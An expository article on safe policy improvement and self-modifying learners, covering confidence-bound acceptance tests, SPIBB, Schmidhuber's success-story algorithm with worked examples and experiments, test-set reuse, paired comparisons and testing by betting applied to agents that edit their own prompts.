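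3. From these reweighted returns, calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true score.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the baseline, and otherwise keep the old policy.

Splitting the data prevents the algorithm from testing a candidate on the same lucky episodes that made it look good. Reweighting the episodes lets the algorithm use old records to evaluate the candidate without running it, but makes the estimate noisy. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of ten recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such episodes can dominate the result.

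On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, the strictest version of the test never approved a change with 50 episodes but approved changes with 900. Another version, which approximates the distribution of the average return by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. When Thomas and colleagues ran the procedure repeatedly, it wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and in none on a small grid and an advertising task. Those runs reused test data in a way that their theory doesn't cover after the first change, so the low error rates are an experimental result.

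The guarantee also weakens with repetition. The original paper put the chance of ever approving a policy worse than the baseline at no more than 2δ, however many rounds were run. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to *k*δ for *k* rounds, which is 50% for ten rounds at δ = 5%. Because the baseline stays fixed in these experiments, a new policy can also be approved while being worse than the one it replaces.

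### Keeping the old policy where evidence is thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that the data needed for this kind of reweighting can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their method, SPIBB, restricts which candidates the system may build. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each state, and where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must copy the old policy's probability for that action.

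Suppose that in some state the old policy goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% and waits 20%, and the records contain hundreds of lefts and waits but only three rights. The new policy must still go right 30% of the time. It can give the other 70% to going left or waiting, whichever looks better.

The guarantee allows the new policy to be slightly worse than the old one. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states that, with a probability above 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the old policy's.

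Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new random records. Ordinary learning raised the average score, but its worst 1% of runs scored very badly, sometimes even with large sets of records, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared only once or twice in the records. SPIBB's worst 1% scored at least as well as the old policy, except for a slight shortfall when the threshold was low and there were ten recorded episodes. SPIBB's caution made it do worse than ordinary learning in other environments, where the old policy was poor and records were few.

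The theorem explains little of the method's success in keeping performance up in these environments. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula for a sufficient number of visits gives about 8 million for each action in each square of the grid. The main comparisons used thresholds of 20 or fewer, and at such settings the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) makes the method less rigid by replacing the threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the system has to infer the old policy, such as the habits of farmers, from the records. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen,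 2026) also restricts the policy to actions that are safe with high probability, given the records and a list of unsafe states. This restriction improved average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

These methods measure the size of a change by its effect on behaviour, which can differ completely from the size of the edit to the program's text. Replacing "<" with ">" in one line can reverse every decision a program makes, while rewriting a thousand lines can leave its behaviour unchanged. Limiting the number of edited lines therefore gives none of the protection described here.

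Measuring behaviour directly is also difficult, because many programs are deterministic. If the new version acts differently in a single state, all the probability there moves to another action and the KL divergence is infinite. The trust-region bound is then useless, even for an edit that only fixes a rare fault. Reweighting old episodes has a similar problem, since an episode's weight drops to zero if the new version would have acted differently at any step. The theory fits better when an agent changes the weights of its language model, because the model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same 2015 bound.

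Conservative policy iteration suggests that any edit can be made small by letting the new code make only a small share of the decisions. This works when the effects of a decision fade. But a single decision can permanently change a self-modifying program. Even if the new code makes only 1% of decisions, the chance that it makes at least one of the next 100 is 63%. The bound accounts for this, since a permanent loss makes ε very large, but the safe share then becomes too small to be useful. Very small steps can also leave a system stuck at a version that no small change improves.

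A self-modifying program might apply SPIBB's rule by running its old code on unfamiliar inputs. It would need a way to count how many similar inputs it has already processed. Laroche and colleagues measured similarity by the distance between states in a helicopter simulation, but there is no equally obvious way to measure how similar two software bugs are.

The acceptance step of Thomas and colleagues transfers most easily, because the step doesn't depend on how the system produced the candidate. A coding agent can often run the candidate on fresh tasks and calculate the confidence bound from the results, without reweighting old records. It should compare each candidate with the current version rather than the original, because two edits that each pass against the original can still fail together, as the pump's two valves do.

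## How does the success-story algorithm undo changes, and how well has it worked?

The success-story algorithm lets every change take effect immediately and undoes it later if reward has not come in faster since, whereas proofs and limits on the size of a change apply beforehand. The system needs only a clock, a running total of reward and copies of its old settings, with no model of its environment, but the guarantee covers only past performance.

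The method grew out of Schmidhuber's report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), which introduced *incremental self-improvement*, a design in which a program learns how to change itself. Schmidhuber earlier called the undoing procedure environment-independent reinforcement acceleration (EIRA), a name he used for a technical note in June 1995. That note became the basis of the book chapter *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1999). The 1997 paper by Schmidhuber and colleagues sets out the full algorithm and also describes the maze program.

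### The stack and the test

The algorithm uses a stack, a store from which the last item added is the first to come out. Before the system changes any part of its policy, it puts a copy of the old part on the stack. In the maze program, these parts are the probabilities for the places that the successful script used, so the program doesn't have to copy the whole table. The stack also holds *tags*, each of which records a time and the total reward collected by then. The saved parts above a tag belong to changes that the system made after that time.

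Every so often, the system calls the algorithm. Let *t* be the current time and *R*(*t*) the total reward so far.

1. If there is no tag on the stack, add the tag (*t*, *R*(*t*)) and stop.
2. Otherwise find the newest tag, from time *t*′, and the one below it, from time *t*″. If there is only one tag, use the start of life instead, with *t*″ = 0 and *R*(*t*″) = 0.
3. Compare the reward per unit of time since *t*′ with the reward per unit of time since *t*″. If the first is strictly higher, add the tag (*t*, *R*(*t*)) and stop.
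4. If it isn't, take off the saved parts above the newest tag, latest first, and put each back into the policy. Then remove the tag itself and return to step 1.

The comparison in step 3 is

(*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*′))/(*t* − *t*′) > (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*″))/(*t* − *t*″)

The order in step 4 matters because the system may have changed the same part several times, and the oldest copy must be restored last.

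If *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ are the times of the tags that survive a call, they satisfy the success-story criterion:

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₙ))/(*t* − *t*ₙ)

The first term is the average over the system's whole life, including the time it spends on learning and testing. A method of finding improvements therefore has to improve the system enough to make up for the time it uses.

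### A worked example

Suppose a system calls the algorithm at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400, when its total reward is 10, 30, 60 and 70. It makes change A just after the first call, B after the second and C after the third.

At step 100 the stack is empty, so the system adds the tag (100, 10). At step 200 it has earned 0.2 per step since step 100 and 0.15 per step over its whole life, so A stays and the system adds the tag (200, 30). At step 300 the rate is 0.3 since step 200 and 0.25 since step 100. A and B both stay, and the system adds the tag (300, 60). The call at step 400 takes three comparisons:

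| Tags compared | Rate since the newer | Rate since the older | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 200 | 10/100 = 0.1 | 40/200 = 0.2 | Undo C |
| 200 and 100 | 40/200 = 0.2 | 60/300 = 0.2 | Undo B |
| 100 and start of life | 60/300 = 0.2 | 70/400 = 0.175 | Keep A |

The system then adds the tag (400, 70) and continues with the policy it had after change A.

The algorithm removes B because of a tie, even though the 100 steps after B were the best so far. It evaluates B on everything since step 200, including the poor stretch after C. If C earned a steady 0.1 per step, an evaluation at any point between steps 300 and 400 would have removed C and kept B. When an evaluation comes too late, the algorithm can remove a good change because of a bad one that followed it.

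### Why comparing two tags is enough

The criterion requires all the tags to be in order, but the algorithm compares only neighbouring tags at the top of the stack and stops at the first success. Schmidhuber and colleagues cite earlier papers for the short proof that this is enough.

The surviving tags divide the system's life into stretches, each with its own reward rate. The rate since *t*″ is a weighted average of the rate between *t*″ and *t*′ and the rate since *t*′, so it lies between them. The rate since *t*′ is therefore higher than the rate since *t*″ exactly when it is higher than the rate between *t*″ and *t*′. This means the test in step 3 checks whether the latest stretch has a higher rate than the stretch before it.

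1. Whenever the system added a tag above an existing one, the latest stretch had just passed this test.
2. Neither of the two stretches has changed since then, because their rewards are in the past and a stack never loses a lower tag before a higher one. The rates of the stretches between surviving tags therefore rise from each to the next.
3. If the present call passes the test, the stretch from the newest tag to now has a higher rate than the one before it. All the stretches, from the start of life to now, are then in rising order.
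4. The rate since any tag is a weighted average over the stretches after it, and all of those have higher rates than the stretch just before it. Adding that earlier stretch lowers the average. So the rate since each tag is higher than the rate since the tag before it, which is the criterion.

In the example at step 300, the three stretches have reward rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Measured up to step 300, the reward rate is 0.2 over the whole life, 0.25 since step 100 and 0.3 since step 200. On a graph of total reward against time, a line through the surviving tags gets steeper at each one.

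The test also takes little computation. Each call adds one tag and each failed comparison removes one, so the test makes at most two comparisons per call on average over the system's lifetime.

### Credit for early changes

The reward rate since a change includes reward from later changes that the first one made possible. Suppose a system earns 0.1 per step and at step 100 changes the way it looks for improvements. Its reward stays the same until step 200, when the new search method finds a change that raises it to 0.5 per step. By step 300 the total is 10 + 10 + 50 = 70, so the rate is 0.3 since step 100 and 0.23 over the whole life. The change to the search method therefore stays, although it did not raise reward directly. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this as one of the method's main strengths.

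If the system had called the algorithm at step 200, both rates would have been 0.1, and the algorithm would have removed the new search method because of the tie, just before the method began to increase reward. A change that lowers reward at first is even more likely to be undone. The designers therefore let the policy decide when to call the algorithm. If the policy tends to evaluate too early, it loses useful changes and gets less reward, and the algorithm can then undo whatever change caused this tendency. Schmidhuber also claims that the method learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. This is plausible when rewards are frequent and the system runs for a long time, but the criterion does not measure reliability.

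Schmidhuber and colleagues describe several limits on what the algorithm can achieve. In general environments, no method is guaranteed to keep raising reward per fixed interval or to find the policy with the highest total reward. They can say nothing general about how fast the system will improve. If reward keeps falling whatever the system does, only an empty history of changes satisfies the criterion. Between calls, the algorithm relies on the assumption that surviving changes will remain useful.

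They do claim that where lasting improvements are possible and every instruction keeps some probability of being chosen, the system "cannot help getting better", because it continues to generate changes and keeps those that meet the criterion. This is too strong if "better" means a higher true score, because the reward rate can also rise through luck or easier tasks.

### The maze experiments

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on the maze program with its seven goals. The first set of tasks contained goals 1 to 4, and each of the three later sets added the next goal. The program worked through each set ten times, finding the goals in order of distance, and earned more reward for shorter paths. In one version, it reset its table to equal probabilities whenever the set changed, and in the other it kept the table.

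| | Edits only | Edits with undoing |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps, with resets | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Total steps, table carried over | 1,820,000 | 873,000 |
| Changes in force at the end, with resets | 377 | 61 |
| Changes in force at the end, table carried over | 996 | 63 |

With undoing, the program did better when it kept its table than when it forgot everything at each new set. Without undoing, the reverse was true. The algorithm removed enough of the harmful changes left from earlier sets that old experience helped.

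The largest saving came at the point where the program had overfitted to goal 5. In the first round with the new goal 6 and the table carried over, the search for all the goals in the set took 192,000 steps without undoing and 85,000 with it. While the program looked for goal 6, time passed without enough new reward. The rate since a recent tag falls fastest in such a period, because that tag has the fewest steps and rewards behind it. So the algorithm removed recent edits, which made the jump instruction more likely again and sped up the search. (The paper's text puts the gains in these first rounds at 13% to 26%, but these numbers imply a gain of 126%, so "26%" is probably a misprint.)

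These totals need some caution because each comes from one simulation, at the learning rate that gave the lowest total among those tried between 0.01 and 0.95. The runs with undoing also had a little random noise in the learning rate, which tended to help them and harm runs without undoing. Most of the advantage over a search that never learns came from the edits alone. First encounters with the four sets took 39.4 million steps with a fixed table, 1.6 million with edits and resets, and 0.98 million with undoing as well. Wiering and Schmidhuber had already reported in 1996 that EIRA added significant speedups to the large gains from learning.

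The evidence on learning rates is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on picking the best rate. With undoing, the program solved every task at every learning rate within 100 million steps. When the table was carried over without undoing, only low learning rates worked. The best learning rate was also four times higher with undoing (0.2 instead of 0.05). A system that can reverse its mistakes can risk larger changes than the trust-region methods, which have to keep every change small.

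Undoing left some old changes in place. In the tenth and last round of each set, the program needed 9,920 steps in total when the table was carried over and 6,230 when it was reset. Old changes can satisfy the criterion even when a fresh start would do better, because the algorithm never compares them with a fresh start.

### Policies that change how they change themselves

The maze program edits its table by a fixed routine. In incremental self-improvement, the policy also decides which edits to make and when. Schmidhuber and colleagues built a small version with 50 program cells and a table of probabilities for the contents of each cell. The system fills the cells at random according to the table and runs the result. Five of its seven instructions add, subtract, multiply, copy a number or jump back to the first cell. The sixth raises a chosen probability by 15%, and the seventh ends a series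 of edits. Because the table determines how often the editing instruction comes up and what it changes, an edit can affect how the system makes later edits.

The system had to learn five functions in order of difficulty. The first was *x* + *y*, the second *x* + *y* − *z*, and the last (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. The reward was 1 if an answer's error was below 0.0001 and 0 otherwise. After about 100 million trials, the system computed the last function almost perfectly. Its most probable program used two subtractions to compute *x* + *y* − *z* and then squared the result three times. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials on average.

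The system made roughly 500,000 edits during its life, and about 200 were still in force at the end. It raised the frequency of its editing instruction soon after the start and lowered it near the end, when there was little left to learn. This is a rare example of a program learning how often to modify itself.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from undoing. The paper doesn't compare the system with a copy that never undoes anything, and its comparison with random search doesn't account for help from the sequence of tasks, where most functions are one instruction away from the previous one. The experiment also didn't fully test whether a policy can learn to time its own evaluations. The general design lets the policy choose how many nonzero rewards to wait for after a series of edits, but the researchers fixed this number at five.

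Because the system waits for a reward before each evaluation, an edit that stops all reward also stops evaluations, and so stays in place. The designers prevented any probability from falling below 0.001, so the system could still eventually find a reward by chance, but there was no limit on how long that might take. Limiting the time between evaluations would be an easy fix.

### Agents that share a world

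Other experiments put several learners in one environment, where each learner's tasks change as the others learn. In one experiment, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other in a space of 600 by 500 pixels before either could reach a goal. At first they reached it about once every 300,000 cycles. Over four simulations, the average trial was 60 times shorter after 130,000 trials. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, could not solve this task.

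In another experiment, each of three agents was both predator and prey. An agent gained 1 for catching its prey and lost 1 when its own predator caught it. All three built up growing stacks of surviving changes. Their rewards always add up to zero, so they can't all have raised their average reward over the same period, but all three stacks could still grow because each agent measures its progress from its own tags. The growing stacks are therefore weak evidence of skill, although the researchers say the agents did discover better ways of chasing and escaping.

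Two papers continued this work with animats, or simulated animals: *Using the Success-Story Algorithm for Training Animats with Self-Modifying Policies* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1998) and *Solving a complex prisoner's dilemma with self-modifying policies* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1998). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The perception instructions in some of this early work checked for particular objects, so designers had to know in advance which ones an agent might meet.

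A 2019 manuscript from the University of Southampton, *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, addressed this restriction. It gave a self-modifying policy a neural network that the policy could consult on demand and also modify, and it used the success-story algorithm to evaluate the changes. The agents lived in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, saw only the four squares next to them, and got a reward only at the goal. They received no signal when one attempt ended and the next began. In the ten difficult mazes, each agent had 80 million steps.

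With random starting positions in those mazes, the plain self-modifying policy ended at about 2% of the best possible reward rate, and the version with a small network reached 8%. DRQN, a conventional deep learning system with memory, reached about 40% on its own and about 50% when a self-modifying policy decided when to use it, but that difference was not statistically significant. In easy mazes, DRQN alone did better, with nearly 70% against just over 60%. The combined system got stuck less often. It learned to rely on DRQN near the goal, where its suggested actions were good, and to use it less in misleading corridors.

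These results are more encouraging for self-modifying policies than for undoing changes, because the study had no version without the success-story algorithm. The combined system also never put its network's ordinary training updates on the stack, so the algorithm could not undo them. Unlike in the 1997 design, only actions counted as taking time, so the system could use any amount of computation without lowering its reward rate.

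Among the changes that survived, the researchers found a sudden peak in those made near the end of the system's life. The algorithm had evaluated these only a few times and had not yet removed the ones that would fail later. The researchers also suspect that some additions to the network slightly lowered reward but survived because the algorithm evaluated them together with more useful changes.

The stack can also grow without limit over a long lifetime. Fitness monotonic execution, a more recent method, avoids this by giving weaker versions less computing time instead of restoring old ones.

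### When luck decides

The criterion takes measured reward at face value. Suppose a system has succeeded at 50 of its first 100 attempts, each worth 1 unit of reward. It adds its first tag, makes a change and calls the algorithm again after 10 or 100 more attempts. The change stays if the success rate since then is above 50%. The chance of this follows from the binomial distribution:

| True success rate after the change | Kept after 10 attempts | Kept after 100 attempts |
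|---|---|---|
| 40% (harmful) | 17% | 2% |
| 50% (useless) | 38% | 46% |
| 60% (useful) | 63% | 97% |

Waiting longer helps the system distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, but a useless change still passes nearly half the time, even after a long wait. Its measured reward rate is about equally likely to be above or below the old one.

Later evaluations remove most of the useless changes that survive by chance. A theorem about random walks, which the mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen proved in the 1950s, can be used to estimate how many remain. Suppose no change has any effect, calls come at regular intervals, and the reward between calls varies only by chance. At the *n*th call, the average number of earlier tags that survive is at most 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is about 6.5 after 1,000 calls. So the algorithm is quite good at keeping useless changes from accumulating, although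 it sets no limit on the chance of keeping one. The few that remain together satisfy the criterion even though the system has not improved.

### When the tasks change

A system can also mistake a change in its tasks for an effect of its own edits. Suppose it earns a reward of 0.1 per step for 100 steps, then makes a change that halves its ability. At the same moment, its tasks become three times as rewarding for unrelated reasons. It now earns 0.15 per step, but would have earned 0.3 without the change. At step 200, the algorithm keeps the harmful change because the average reward per step since the change (0.15) is higher than the average over the system's whole life (0.125).

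The algorithm can just as easily make the opposite error and undo a change that helped. Suppose a change doubles the system's ability while the tasks become a third as rewarding. The system then earns 0.067 per step, which is below its lifetime average of 0.083, so the algorithm undoes the change and the system's earnings drop to 0.033 per step.

If a system goes long enough without reward, the algorithm undoes every change. In the earlier example, changes A and B are in place at step 300 and the total reward is 60. Suppose all reward then stops because of a fault elsewhere. A call at step 350 removes B, because the reward rate since step 200 is no longer higher than the rate since step 100 (both are 0.2). A call at step 600 removes A, because the rate since step 100 is no longer higher than the lifetime average (both are 0.1). The system is back to its original policy, although nothing was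 wrong with either change. When the fault ends, it has to learn both again.

An informal reimplementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, ran into this problem in a 5-by-5 maze. An agent starts in the middle and must find a goal in one corner, then in each of the other corners in turn. It learns by a standard method that makes actions more likely if good rewards follow them. Under the strict criterion, the first few attempts at each new task caused the algorithm to undo every change on the stack, because reward drops when the goal moves. The programmers therefore exempted each change from evaluation until it had been in use for 200 steps.

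Even with this exemption, the results were mixed. Over ten runs, agents with undoing solved 83% of their attempts late in each task, agents without it solved 70%, and agents that started each task with a fresh policy solved all of them. On the third task, agents with undoing did slightly worse than agents without it, with 43% against 50%. In one of the runs, however, the agent with undoing solved every late attempt at the third task and the agent without it solved none, so the exact totals from the single simulations of 1997 should be treated with caution. The small maze also favours fresh starts, because each task in it is easy to learn from scratch.

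Neither a longer wait nor a statistical test would fully solve this problem. They can show that reward really has changed, but not why.

### Restoring the policy does not restore the world

The stack contains only old parts of the policy. After an undo, the agent is still wherever the bad change took it, and anything it broke stays broken. Any other agents that have adapted to its behaviour in the meantime don't return to their old policies either.

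Such damage can also make the algorithm remove changes that did not cause it. Suppose a system earns 0.1 per step until step 100, when change A raises this to 0.3. By step 200 it has collected 40 units of reward. Change B then damages its equipment, and every policy earns only a sixth as much as before, so the system earns 0.05 per step with A in place. At step 300, the algorithm correctly removes B, but the damage remains and the system still earns 0.05 per step. If the system calls the algorithm every 100 steps, A stays in place until step 600, when the reward rate since step 100 no longer exceeds the lifetime average, as both are 0.1. The algorithm then undoes A, which was still tripling the system's reward, and the rate falls to 0.017 per step.

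The 1997 maze study could not reveal this kind of failure because the researchers returned the agent to its starting position before each new script. A software agent has similar protection if it works on a disposable copy of its files, but not if a change leads it to delete the only copy, send a message or spend money. Only a check before the change takes effect can prevent those losses.

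## How much evidence should one candidate show before it is adopted?

Testing a candidate before adoption prevents lasting damage only if the acceptance rule separates candidates that are better from those that scored higher by chance. The greedy rule, which adopts any candidate with a higher measured score, often fails to do this. Statistical rules require stronger evidence, and testing by betting lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This method limits the chance of adopting a candidate that is no better than the current version to, say, 5%, but it also rejects many small improvements.

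### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Suppose a candidate and the current version each have a true score of 50% on a 40-task test. If their results are independent, the candidate scores higher 46% of the time and ties 9% of the time. Even a candidate with a true score of 45% scores higher about 29% of the time. If a system adopts every candidate that scores higher, and retests the current version each time, it will adopt about 14 of 30 candidates that are exactly as good as the current version.

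Keeping the current version's old score instead of retesting it reduces the number of false acceptances, because a version adopted by luck leaves a high score that the next candidate must beat. Among equally good candidates, the *n*th has at most a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of setting a new record, so 1,000 of them lead to no more than about 6.5 adoptions on average. But a lucky score also keeps out real improvements. The calculation assumes that earlier test results don't influence later candidates, but in a self-modifying system they do.

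### Reusing the same tests

A proposer can overfit a test set without seeing it, using only the scores it receives. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to do this in machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers to hidden questions and learn only their score. A participant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each question. With 4,000 questions, a kept list is right about 50.6% of the time on average. A vote of 500 such lists is right on about 61% of the hidden questions, but on only about half of new ones.

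Ordinary analysis can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst picked 500 attributes correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test records was over 63%.

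An acceptance rule reveals less than a score, because the proposer learns only whether a candidate passed. But a theorem by Dwork and colleagues shows that even these answers can weaken the test's guarantee as they accumulate. Suppose that any candidate fixed in advance has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. If at most one of the first 19 candidates has passed, there are 20 possible histories, because either none passed or exactly one did. Each history may lead the proposer to a different 20th candidate, and the test tasks may favour any of them. The upper limit on the 20th candidate's chance of passing by luck is therefore 20 × 5% = 100%.

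Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the test data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it reports the test result with random noise added. In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the test records.

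The damage from reuse is often much smaller than these worst cases. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real competition and found little overfitting. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check for a clear gain over their previous best in effect follow the Ladder. The greedy rule gives less protection because a candidate can be adopted with a lead of only one task.

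### Scoring both versions on the same tasks

If the two versions face different tasks, one may score higher because its tasks were easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how much this matters for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models are compared as if each had faced its own random set of problems, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The same calculation for 40 tasks gives about 22 points.

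A *paired comparison* tests the candidate and the current version on the same tasks and ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. A *win* is a task that only the candidate solves, and a *loss* is one that only the current version solves. In both comparisons below, the candidate solves 26 of 40 tasks and the current version solves 20.

| | Versions mostly agree | Versions often disagree |
|---|---|---|
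| Both solve the task | 19 | 10 |
| Wins | 7 | 16 |
| Losses | 1 | 10 |
| Neither solves the task | 13 | 4 |
| Chance of at least this many wins if wins and losses are equally likely | 3.5% | 16% |

A lead of six tasks is much stronger evidence when the two versions get the same result on most tasks. We can ignore the tasks on which they agree when testing whether the candidate is better, because the difference between the true scores is the probability of a win (only the candidate succeeds) minus the probability of a loss (only the current version succeeds). The candidate is therefore better exactly when wins are more likely than losses.

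Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparison wherever practical, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. In one of his examples, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third, so a third fewer questions give the same precision.

Results on related tasks are not independent evidence. If ten questions concern one passage, a candidate that happens to read it correctly may win all ten, and counting those wins separately would overstate the evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases of them.

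An ordinary paired test also requires the designers to fix the number of tasks in advance. Suppose a system checks the result after every task on which the versions differ, and adopts the candidate as soon as the chance of getting that many wins by luck falls below 5%. A candidate that is only as good as the current version will pass within 20 such tasks almost 10% of the time, and is certain to pass eventually if testing can go on forever. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

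### Testing by betting

Testing by betting lets the system check the evidence after every task. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will win the next task on which the versions differ. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. The system adopts the candidate if wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false acceptance. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the current version.

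The error limit follows from the fact that nobody can expect to make money in a fair or unfavourable game.

1. Suppose the candidate is no better than the current version. Whatever has happened so far, it wins the next differing task with a probability *p* of at most 1/2. On average, the task multiplies wealth by *p*(1 + λ) + (1 − *p*)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2*p* − 1), which is at most 1.
2. Let the gambler stop on reaching 1/α, or after *N* tasks if that comes first. Average wealth starts at 1 and no bet raises it, so average wealth at the end is at most 1.
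3. Let *q* be the probability that wealth reached 1/α. Wealth is never negative, so these cases alone contribute at least *q*/α to the average. Therefore *q*/α ≤ 1, and *q* ≤ α.
4. This holds for every *N*, so it also holds if testing has no time limit.

The mathematician Jean Ville published this result, now called *Ville's inequality*, in 1939. It limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α. Stopping early can only remove opportunities to reach it, so the system can check any number of times. But the system can't reset wealth to 1 after a bad start and try the same candidate again, because the second attempt would add another chance of error. It must also choose each bet before observing its outcome.

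With α = 0.05, the gambler's wealth must reach 20. If λ = 0.5, seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and an eighth to 25.6, so eight are enough. One loss halves the wealth and raises the number of wins needed to ten.

| Losses | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 16 |

The seven wins and one loss in the earlier example would pass a paired test fixed at eight differing tasks, but here they raise wealth only to 8.5, which is not enough to pass. A test that allows checking the results at any time requires stronger evidence than one with a fixed sample size.

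### The improvements it misses

The error limit does not measure power. The next table gives the chance of adoption when the versions differ on 20 tasks. The greedy rule adopts the candidate if it has more wins than losses after all 20 results.

| Probability that the candidate wins a differing task | Greedy rule | Betting, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (harmful) | 13% | 0.3% |
| 50% (useless) | 41% | 2% |
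| 60% | 76% | 11% |
| 70% | 95% | 35% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 72% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 97% |

A useless candidate passes 2% of the time instead of 5%, partly because testing ends after 20 differing tasks and partly because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

More tasks don't necessarily help a candidate that wins 60% of the time. If it wins 60 of 100 differing tasks, wealth is 1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰, or about 0.03. A paired test fixed at 100 differing tasks would accept this result, since a useless candidate does that well only 2.8% of the time. The gambler loses money because a loss costs more than a win gains: after one of each, wealth is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In the long run, wealth grows only if

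*p* log(1 + λ) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − λ) > 0

With λ = 0.5, this requires *p* to be above about 63%. If a true improvement wins less often than that, its wealth tends to shrink, so it can pass only through early luck.

Smaller bets can detect smaller improvements, but they need more tasks. Wealth grows fastest at λ = 2*p* − 1, which is 0.2 for a candidate that wins 60% of the time. With that bet, wealth typically takes about 150 differing tasks to reach 20, and even a candidate that wins every one would need 17.

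Designers don't know *p* in advance, but they can split the initial wealth between several gamblers. The error limit still holds for the total, because an average of fair games is also fair. If two gamblers each start with half the wealth, and one bets λ = 0.5 while the other bets λ = 0.2, a perfect candidate needs nine straight wins instead of eight. If a candidate wins 120 of 200 differing tasks, their combined wealth reaches 28, whereas betting 0.5 alone would leave about 0.001. Ramdas and colleagues also describe methods that adjust each bet to the results so far. They warn against ever betting everything, because a gambler with no money can't recover, however strong the later evidence is.

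### Betting on changes to a prompt

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applied this test to agents that revise their own instructions. The agents used Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. The acceptance rule used the same 40 development tasks throughout, and a separate set of 120 audit tasks measured whether each adopted edit had raised accuracy. PACE used λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05.

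In one set of experiments, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would produce a large gain, and ran each rule five times with each of the two larger models.

| Model and rule | Changes per run | False acceptances | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 ± 3 |
| 1.5 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
| 3 billion, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 ± 30 |
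| 3 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

PACE adopted the one real improvement in every run and nothing else. With the smaller model, the greedy rule's extra changes did no lasting harm on average. With the larger model, some of the greedy rule's runs lost much of the gain, although ZayxShawn cautions that the difference between the averages is within the variation between runs. Five correct adoptions per model are too few to show that false adoptions are rare. If 45% of PACE's adoptions were false, all five would still be correct 5% of the time.

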